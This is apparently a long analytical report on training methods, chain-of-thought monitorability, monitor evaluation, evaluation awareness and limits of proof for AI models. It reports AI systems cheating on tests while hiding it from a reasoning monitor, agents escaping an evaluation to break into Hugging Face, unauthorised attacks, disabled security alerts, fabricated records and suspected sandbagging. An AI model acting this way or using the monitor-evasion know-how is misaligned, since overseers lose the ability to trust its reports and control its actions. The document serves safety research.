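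This is unusually precise control over what a model learns, but the effect varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for roughly 78 per cent of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, while results for some other families hardly changed. The researchers also trained each model only once.

The control is also easy to reverse for anyone who has the parameters and the missing data. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than 80 dollars of computing. AISI, which took part in the study, describes filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than 100 dollars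 of computing if suitable text were available. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text would be the main obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. This matters greatly for models that anyone can download, but less for a developer who keeps the parameters private and wants to know what its own model can do.

These filters worked much better than Sindlinger and colleagues' filter for single facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole subject, including most of the text from which a model could have inferred the missing facts. Removing only the sentences that link Paris to France leaves other text about geography in the data, and a model might infer the link from that. Filtering therefore seems to suit specialised knowledge confined to a small part of the data.

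### Shifting tendencies

Removing bad examples is less reliable for changing how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. A model may also need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. Both explanations are still hypotheses.

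Developers can add training text that describes how a model should behave, instead of removing text. Liu and colleagues summarise several 2026 projects that did this with synthetic documents, written by another model for the purpose. Cho and colleagues trained models on descriptions of desired principles before the usual alignment training, so that the later training would generalise better. Another group used documents about a model following its specification (the developer's written account of how it should behave), so that training on one rule would carry over to the others. Other projects used stories and descriptions of AI systems with good motives. According to Liu and colleagues, such documents give the model a better starting point and make its later alignment more robust.

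One study found that a tendency can be trained fairly directly. The researchers generated 5,000 prompts for each value, kept only the responses that followed the value, and fine-tuned models on them. This consistently moved models towards the chosen value, as did training on pairs of better and worse responses. The effects on the other 65 values are harder to predict, and the researchers' best method does so only moderately well.

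Synthetic text can also have the opposite of its intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents that contained false biology, but the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the removed subject. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess at multiple-choice questions, and that documents rewritten one at a time did not give the models a coherent false belief. Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so the failure may be due to how these documents were written.

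### Fixing one answer to a new question

Knowing how much training will shift a model's overall tendency isn't enough to predict which answers will change. If training raises the share of scenarios in which a model sides with honesty from 60 to 70 per cent, the model still sides against honesty in 30 per cent, and the average doesn't show which scenarios those are. A developer can test a particular question and train the model until it answers correctly, but can no longer use that question to test how the model handles new ones.

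Li and colleagues show most clearly how far the methods fall short for individual inputs. They made 200 versions of each of eight questions by adding a few random tokens to the end, which left the meaning essentially unchanged. They then sampled 30 responses to every version from models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice. Across versions of the same question, the average harmfulness score had a typical spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The distance that had worked so well across different questions was almost unrelated to this variation, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12.

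Li and colleagues got better predictions with a more detailed method. They fitted a set of weights $v$ so that $(h - \mu) \cdot v$ predicted the harmfulness of answers to the 822 earlier questions, then applied the same weights to the altered questions. The correlations were 0.53 to 0.75 for random tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. Fitting the weights required the fine-tuned model's answers to the 822 questions, so the method cannot predict the effects of training beforehand. A developer who already has such answers could use it to look for other wordings that might produce harmful ones. However, the correlations come from grouped averages, and a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation between paraphrases unexplained.

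Removing knowledge limits individual answers more firmly, because a model that has never learned a fact can't recall it. But the model can still guess, or find the fact in a document the user supplies. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered a question correctly only when given the relevant passage, so their conclusions depended on an input the developer had not chosen.

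## How architecture and training method change what a model writes down

A developer's choices also affect how much of its reasoning a model writes down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect unwritten reasoning and controllability. Unwritten reasoning is the ability to solve problems without writing intermediate steps, and controllability is the ability to follow instructions about what the chain of thought may contain or look like. A model that reasons well without writing may leave a monitor little to read, and one that controls its chain of thought well could in principle leave out what the monitor is meant to detect.

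Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

### Reasoning that needs no text

The study's measure of pretraining is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens with total loss $L(\theta)$, this is

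$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\big(L(\theta)/T\big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity plausibly goes with better unwritten reasoning, because human text often gives a result without the working, such as the total at the bottom of an invoice. To predict the total, a model has to do some of the addition in its activations.

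The link would also help explain why the change came in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has published the perplexities of the company's base models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, but improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The comparison is rough, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text to test on.

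GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is unusually good at reasoning without writing out its steps. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable solved 20 per cent of a set of tasks, Astra would solve about 68 per cent, and if Fable solved 5 per cent, Astra would solve about 31 per cent.

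AISI tests frontier models before release and tracks the properties that monitoring relies on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Looped layers

Astra also has a new architectural feature called recurrent depth. The output of a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers two or more times before it produces a token. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

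Running all 60 layers of the earlier example twice would raise the approximate bound on opaque serial depth from 4,920 to 9,840, because the approximation is proportional to the number of layers. Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth adds little compared with what a model gains by writing, but it matters for problems near the limit. A 40-layer network that follows one swap of the cups per layer could follow 80 swaps instead of 40 if its layers ran twice. Critics worry more about later models, which might loop many more times.

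It is less clear whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI said it was confident architectural changes had not caused the decline. OpenAI linked the decline to Astra's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. Two months later, OpenAI found in its own study that some architectural changes improve this ability. The statement and the study could both be right, for example if the changes that mattered in the study were not the ones made in Astra. But if this ability makes a model harder to monitor, architecture remains a possible cause of the decline, and the correlation alone doesn't justify OpenAI's confidence.

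### Reasoning in vectors

A more radical design would carry activations directly from one pass to the next instead of turning them into a token first. This is called latent reasoning, or "neuralese" in Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. The first layer would receive the intermediate result as a list of thousands of numbers.

Its appeal is that a list of numbers can carry far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most $\log_2 200{,}000$, or about 17.6 bits. A list of 4,096 numbers stored with 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much. A model would not use all this capacity, but it would no longer have to fit each intermediate result into a token.

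However, nobody can read the list, so a developer would have to rely on probes, feature dictionaries and similar tools, which miss things even in models that write their reasoning out. Ten thousand passes could also form one continuous computation with no readable steps, whereas Astra's loop, according to Understanding AI, runs only until the model produces its next token.

Developers can also try to make a model write down more of its reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to end its passes early on tokens that are easy to predict. With less computation available inside its layers, the model should do more of its reasoning in writing. The paper presents better monitorability as an expected result of this proposal.

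A simpler option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from December 2025, found that this could match a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. Inc. Russia notes that the extra computing power could be expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. So some of the decline in readable reasoning is due to cost, and developers could avoid it by paying for more computing power.

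### How controllability changed during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task adds an instruction about the chain of thought to an ordinary test problem. For example, the model might be told to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain keyword or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

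The 13 models tested rarely followed instructions about their reasoning. OpenAI reports that current frontier models did so 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of the time. The same models followed instructions about their final answers 37.8 to 69.3 per cent of the time. The models often noted that they were failing and continued to fail. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", remarked that it had already used it and then used it four more times.

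The Decoder gives a higher upper limit for the chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 36.1 per cent. That model was about a year old, so OpenAI's phrase "current frontier model" probably excludes it. Discussing its high score, one contributor to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, guessed that the model's developer had applied training pressure to its reasoning text.

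Later OpenAI models scored much higher. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports these figures from OpenAI's tests of Astra, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions followed in the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Longer traces are less likely to comply because a single slip makes the whole trace fail. If a trace has 50 sentences and the model is equally and independently likely to slip in each, the three scores correspond to slips in about 7.8, 3.6 and 1.0 per cent of sentences. A drop of a few percentage points in the slip rate can therefore raise the score greatly. At Astra's slip rate, a trace of 500 sentences would comply less than 1 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real slips aren't independent and some instructions are much easier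 than others, but it shows why a model that scores high on short traces may not be able to control long ones.

It also makes the March figures hard to compare with the later ones. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 0.3 per cent was measured at 10,000 characters, perhaps 2,500 tokens. The three figures in the table are for the same range of lengths, so length alone can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 60.9 per cent. But length depends on the model as well as the problem, so the problems on which Astra wrote about 1,000 tokens may not be the ones on which GPT-5.5 did.

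### Why reinforcement learning pushed in both directions

The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

These results need not conflict, because "reinforcement learning" covers rewards for very different things. Training that rewards only correct mathematics does not reward a model for following an instruction to reason in lowercase letters, so the habit of obeying such instructions could easily fade. A broader mix of tasks that rewards following instructions might strengthen the habit and carry it over into the chain of thought. This explanation is a conjecture, but training data does affect monitorability. Earlier work had reported that monitorability improves early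 in reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this improvement depends strongly on the data, and that varied data and instruction-following data play a critical part.

If instruction-following data also raises controllability, then controllability and monitorability could rise together, which would be one reason to treat a high controllability score with caution. Another is that some models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at avoiding a monitor, according to tests described in Inc. Russia's account of the November study. Leaving out a word because a user asked is also quite different from deciding, without being asked, to leave out a motive.

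OpenAI pointed out in March that monitorability could decline even if controllability stayed low, for example if developers trained directly on the reasoning text.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Rewarding a model for honest-looking reasoning and penalising reasoning that reveals bad intentions can teach it to hide those intentions. Suppose a coding model can pass a set of tests honestly 40 per cent of the time, but can pass every time by cheating. If it gets one point for passing, it will learn to cheat, and it may well write down its plan in the chain of thought. If the developer then deducts a point whenever a monitor finds such a plan, cheating openly earns 0 points, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1.

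The developer wanted to encourage honest work, but the model earns more reward by cheating without mentioning it. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it applies only to what the monitor can read. The example assumes that the model can cheat without writing down a plan, so the problem gets worse as the model gets better at reasoning without writing. Rewarding written reasoning is less dangerous when the reasoning that earns the reward also helps the model do the task properly, as correct subtotals might.

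*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues (2025) for the finding that optimisation pressure can reshape a chain of thought, and reports producing this effect in a small model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short Python problems, rewarding it for passing tests it could see and for avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. They then used hidden tests to check which solutions really worked. The trained model cheated on 86.3 per cent of problems, and the monitor flagged 1.4 per cent of the cheats, compared with 2.9 per cent of the other solutions. A flag from this monitor was therefore slight evidence that the model was not cheating.

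OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. This avoids one cause of misleading text, but it does not train the models to write down what a monitor needs.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues propose supplying that reason by rewarding text that is informative about the answer, without using a monitor. Earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly produced limited and inconsistent gains. The new objective increases $I(A; C \mid P)$, the information the chain of thought provides about the answer beyond what the prompt provides.

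To estimate the quantity, the researchers have the model respond $n$ times to a prompt $p$ and calculate how probable each answer $a_i$ would be after each of the $n$ chains of thought. The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|}\left[\log \pi(a_i \mid p, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid p, c_k)\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns and $|a_i|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Take four responses and an answer of one token. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.1. If it has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because the particular text made no difference.

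The method also caps the reward so that the most informative responses in each group earn nothing extra, which directs the training towards the least informative ones. In addition, it penalises the model if its answers after a given chain of thought move too far from those the original model would have given after the same text. This discourages private codes, because a model that started to use "Tuesday" for the second cup would have to change how it answers after reading "Tuesday", which the method penalises.

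On the cheating model, this penalty made a large difference:

| Version of the model | Cheats | Correct solutions | Cheats flagged | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Then rewarded for informative text only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Then trained with the penalty as well | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the penalty, the model mostly stopped solving the problems, and more than two-thirds of its solutions were neither correct nor cheats. The full method was much more useful, cutting undetected cheats from about 85 to 17 per cent of all solutions. However, most of that improvement came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheats.

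Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained to keep its reasoning short, which reduces running costs but had made the model less monitorable. A judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could understand them. On GPQA-Diamond, the combined score had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56.3 per cent of this loss and kept 80.2 per cent of the token savings. It recovered less on questions further from its training data, with 42.4 per cent on a harder version of MMLU and 23.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Anwar and colleagues overstate these results when they say that their method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability. The judge also read only the text, so a higher score could partly reflect reasoning that sounded more plausible.

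*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the method also improved monitorability in the third model, which had become less monitorable after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method also helped with models that had not been degraded. Text monitors and activation probes both became better at predicting unsafe responses. On GPQA, the method did not meaningfully change the model's ability to control its chain of thought once the researchers adjusted for length.

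The results are good evidence that training can make reasoning text more useful. But text can predict an answer without naming its cause. Suppose a model prefers supplier A but doesn't always recommend it. "Supplier A has the better delivery record" predicts the recommendation just as well as "I prefer supplier A", so both can earn the same reward. If the preference is so strong that the model always recommends supplier A, no text earns a reward, because the answer is already certain. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) itself shows that information that predicts the answer is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A monitor may also fail to extract information that the text contains.

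### Networks built to be readable

A developer can try to make the network itself easier to interpret, instead of making its text more informative. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number stands for a concept people named in advance, and later layers can use only these numbers. In a model that judges loan applications, the concepts might be income, existing debts and missed payments. The designer then knows everything the final decision can directly depend on.

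This makes the model less capable whenever something outside the list matters, such as an applicant's signed contract for a better job. The list can be short for loan applications, but a general assistant would need concepts for nearly everything people ask about. The labels can also fail to describe everything the layer carries. If the layer holds precise numbers, the model may learn to store other information in the extra digits. For example, the last two digits of an income score of 0.7312 could carry information about the applicant's postcode, which later layers could learn to use. Restricting each concept to yes or no would leave much less room for this, but would also remove the difference between a modest income and a very low one.

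A weight-sparse transformer keeps the general design of a language model but forces most of its parameters to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a researcher tracing a behaviour has fewer paths to follow. A dense network of the same size can compute anything the sparse one can, because it can set the same parameters to zero, so a sparse model will usually have to be larger to do equally well. Chips designed to multiply full matrices may also gain little speed from the zeros. People still have to interpret the remaining neurons, and even the smallest circuits in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues did not always have a single interpretation.

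Architecture determines how information can get from the prompt to the answer, and training determines what information the model passes on. For example, a developer could hide the question once the model has finished its chain of thought, so that it must answer from the written reasoning alone. The prompt could then affect the answer only through the chain of thought, which would be complete by Jia and colleagues' formula. The chain of thought would be longer because it would have to repeat everything needed for the answer, and anything the model failed to copy would be lost. The text could still omit whatever had biased it, such as a teacher's preference that inflates the length written for the Elbe.

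## What observation of released models adds

Companies that let AI agents write code or use tools often have another model monitor them. The monitor reads the agent's commands and answers, and sometimes its chain of thought, and flags apparent violations. It is still unclear how much reading the chain of thought improves the monitor's judgment. AISI writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

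### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's researchers compared monitors with and without the reasoning in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They could score a monitor only where they already knew the right verdict, so they built three kinds of evaluation:

- In an intervention evaluation, they change the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, a model diagnoses a patient with or without the patient's own opinion in the notes, and the monitor has to say whether the opinion influenced the diagnosis. This is a cue test with a monitor added.
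- A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few known solutions. One problem asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer, all from special relativity. A model that gets it right almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, the result shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with the tests.

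The score, which the researchers call g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how common violations are, so it allows a fair comparison between a model that cheats often and one that cheats rarely.

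Intervention evaluations, like cue tests, must correct for answers that switch by chance. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25 per cent of the time without a hint and 85 per cent of the time with one. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, so a monitor that flags 60 of them gets a full detection score. But this score can overstate detection. If the model followed the hint 80 per cent of the time and guessed the rest of the time, the hint was responsible for 80 of the 85 answers, and a monitor with a full score could have missed a quarter of those. The process evaluations have no clear negative cases, so the second factor is set to 1. The researchers wrote some negative examples by hand to check that the monitor didn't flag everything.

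GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did significantly better when it read only the chain of thought than when it read only the actions and final answers. Reading everything was generally best, and longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked the monitored model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning behind its replies, which helped substantially in many of the evaluations.

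The reasoning was least useful for detecting misbehaviour that required no planning. In tasks where the tools were broken, models sometimes claimed to have finished the work, and some of these lies did not show in the chain of thought. This is consistent with METR's earlier results with complicated clues.

### A monitor that missed more after reading more

AISI obtained the opposite result when it had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security exercise. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it was given only the actions and 51 per cent when it was also given the full chain of thought. Exame refers to an OpenAI system card (a developer's description of a model's tests and risks), presumably the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which was published a week before the article. Exame adds that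 the card doesn't include the number of records or a reason why the monitor got worse.

If both rates refer to the same records, the rounded percentages require at least 37 of them, with 7 missed in one condition and 19 in the other. Even with only 37, a gap that large would be unlikely to be due to chance if the records were independent. They may not be, because repeated runs of one simulated scenario have a lot in common.

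The missing false-alarm rates are a bigger problem. If the monitor also flagged 40 per cent of harmless records when it saw only actions, and 5 per cent when it saw the reasoning as well, its scores on OpenAI's measure would be $0.81 \times 0.60 \approx 0.49$ and $0.49 \times 0.95 \approx 0.47$. The reasoning would then have made the monitor less likely to flag records, but hardly any worse at distinguishing violations from harmless records.

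AISI points to the risk of correlated failures, in which models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. A shared blind spot can't be the whole explanation, because the same monitor did much better when it saw only the actions. Any blind spot would have to concern the reasoning. Perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra too readily accepts the kind of justification it would write itself.

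Some of GPT-6 Astra's justifications could well have misled a monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before the model's release. The model often asked for permission before it went beyond its instructions, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written that the reply was probably automated. A monitor that reads about the supposed approval may allow a forbidden action that it would easily have caught if it had seen only the action. This is a conjecture, which could be tested further by giving the same records to another company's model. AISI may also have used a different simulation for the later comparison.

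The two findings are compatible, because a monitor's access to the reasoning can help on average and still do harm in a particular setting. OpenAI's finding covers many evaluations of models from 2025, while AISI's comes from one simulation with a later agent and a later monitor. A company could protect itself by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, including the reasoning, and investigating whatever either flags. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most 19 per cent of violations but raised more false alarms.

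### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

People also read chains of thought to find out why something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. The agents' actions alone left their motive unclear, because an agent trying to steal the answers to a test may take many of the same steps as one trying to learn how the test is marked.

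METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer key. OpenAI's account, as Business Standard reports it, instead emphasizes that the models became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get at its solutions. Better protection for the answer key would remove the temptation on OpenAI's account, but on METR's the agents would still have had a reason to investigate the scorer.

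Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that doing without the transcripts of the written reasoning would have greatly hampered the investigators' work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Actions during training also give some support to the investigators' view of the motive. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to one of the models and found that the model being trained had searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools. Either an interest in how evaluations work or a search for answers would explain this behaviour.

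METR also found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A message can change what another agent does, so it is harder to dismiss as mere commentary than a remark in a private chain of thought. But agents could also pick up a stated purpose from one another, so hundreds of agents giving the same reason should not be counted as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence.

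A transcript can't confirm that the stated motive produced the behaviour. To test this, an experimenter would have to rerun the agents in a secure copy of the environment, give some of them a full description of the scorer, and see whether those agents stopped trying to get out. Even if they did, the agents could have had another motive that none of them wrote down.

Some incidents are easier to check. OpenAI has described an internal agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, because it took the instruction to include monitoring notifications. Someone who saw only the action might suspect sabotage. The explanation is easy to test. If it is correct, the agent will leave the alerts on when the user's instruction makes an exception for them.

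### Suspecting a test

If an agent tries to understand a scorer, it has either worked out or been told that there is one. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it makes the model's behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to its behaviour in real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI measured how often models mention being evaluated in their chain of thought. They ran six models on a test of whether an agent respects warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases. The suspicions in the real cases were false, so a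 model sometimes treats a real user's work as a test.

Here all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model behaves well because it knows someone is checking. Success also varied greatly with a model's idea of what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the runs in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8 per cent of those in which they took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads). An agent that suspects prompt injection would presumably take the warning for the trick and ignore it.

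That explanation is plausible, but Hsu and Arnesen didn't control what the model guessed. Distrust of the warning from the start might have caused both the wrong guess and the failure, rather than the guess causing the failure. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by randomly choosing half of the runs and telling the model in those runs what the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match the test runs to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

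More realistic tests should help, and OpenAI and Anthropic now build some of theirs from records of real work. But OpenAI says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that a model can detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses even when the surrounding conversation is real.

### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

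Hsu and Arnesen's percentages count only the runs in which a model said it suspected a test. The model that did so in 57 per cent of its runs could have recognised a test in anywhere from about 57 to 100 per cent of them. According to Business Standard, Anthropic concedes similar uncertainty in its 2026 risk report, saying that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, that its ways of measuring this are imperfect, and that the models may also have a better understanding of how they are monitored than researchers think.

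A model can probably recognise a test easily enough to do so without writing anything. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario a model has been given, and warns that this reasoning may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

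A researcher could train a probe to detect when a model suspects a test without saying so, but she would need labelled examples. If she labels each run by whether it really was a test, the probe may learn to spot invented file names, whether or not the model drew any conclusion from them. She could instead label runs by whether the model voiced a suspicion, but she can already count those cases, and runs where the model kept its suspicion unstated may look different.

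Changing the activations avoids part of this problem. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment in which researchers suppressed a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation. The model then mentioned evaluations less often and misbehaved moderately more often, while suppressing random directions had much smaller effects. So some of the model's good behaviour in Anthropic's audits probably depended on a representation connected with being tested. The experiment doesn't show how many runs were affected, and suppressing the direction may have changed other things that differ between tests and conversations.

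Without evidence of this kind, it is easy to read too much into a model's silence about being tested. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* suggests that GPT-6 Astra may be deciding not to write down its awareness of tests. That is possible, but if we interpret frequent mentions of testing as awareness and infrequent mentions as concealed awareness, no number of mentions could be evidence against the suspicion.

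Test results for dangerous abilities raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the most likely explanation is that the model detected that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed. He also notes that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in the newer model. However, the two evaluators may have tested different abilities. The case for his explanation would be much stronger if a little training on correct answers raised the model's scores. This method exposed every sandbagging model in AISI's auditing game.

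### What records of use can and cannot settle

Records of real use avoid some of these problems. They contain the tasks people set, including ambiguous instructions and broken files that no test author would have thought to include, and they can show how often a given failure occurs. The accuracy of that count depends on how failures are detected. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. In other tests, Astra wrote substantially less reasoning when told that its chain of thought was being monitored, and some successful simulated attacks involved no written reasoning. Fewer flags may mean that the model misbehaves less or that a monitor catches less of what it does. The first explanation is more likely if the flags are based mainly on the agent's actions.

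OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which search for failures with a large amount of computing power. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them and fabricating records. Such findings prove that a failure is possible but, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes, they don't show how common it is in ordinary work. They also depend on the auditors' access and resources.

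How often a model does something also depends on the conditions of the test. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that anything not listed was out of bounds, the rate fell substantially, but not to zero. The two conditions differed by only a few sentences, yet neither rate would have been a good estimate of the other. Similarly, the records a company collects before it lets its agents make payments can't contain any mistaken payments by those agents.

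Anthropic wants its safety arguments to include evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring during deployment. This is sensible, but the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent, because a model that understands how it is monitored could undermine both the tests and the monitoring. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI considers it an urgent and unsolved technical problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

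## What mathematics says can and cannot be proved about a trained network

Testing cannot rule out a failure on an untested input, but a proof could, because it would cover every input of a given kind. Several theorems limit what anyone can prove about a trained network, or learn about it with particular tools, but each theorem holds only under specific conditions.

### All programs and one network

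Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does, such as printing "yes" at some point, rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever prints "yes". For any program $P$, someone could write a new program that runs $P$ with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when $P$ finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do this for every program.

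The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. Particular programs may still be analysable, and a tool that sometimes returns "don't know" can avoid this limit. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A language model with a maximum input and output length has finitely many possible prompts and does a finite amount of work on each, so every property of its behaviour can in principle be decided by trying them all.

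In practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly ten tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{10} = 5^{10} \times 10^{40} \approx 10^{47}.$$

A computer that tested a billion billion prompts per second would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ years, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe. For the model alone, the obstacle is the number of prompts to test. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again for an agent that can run code and store data without limit.

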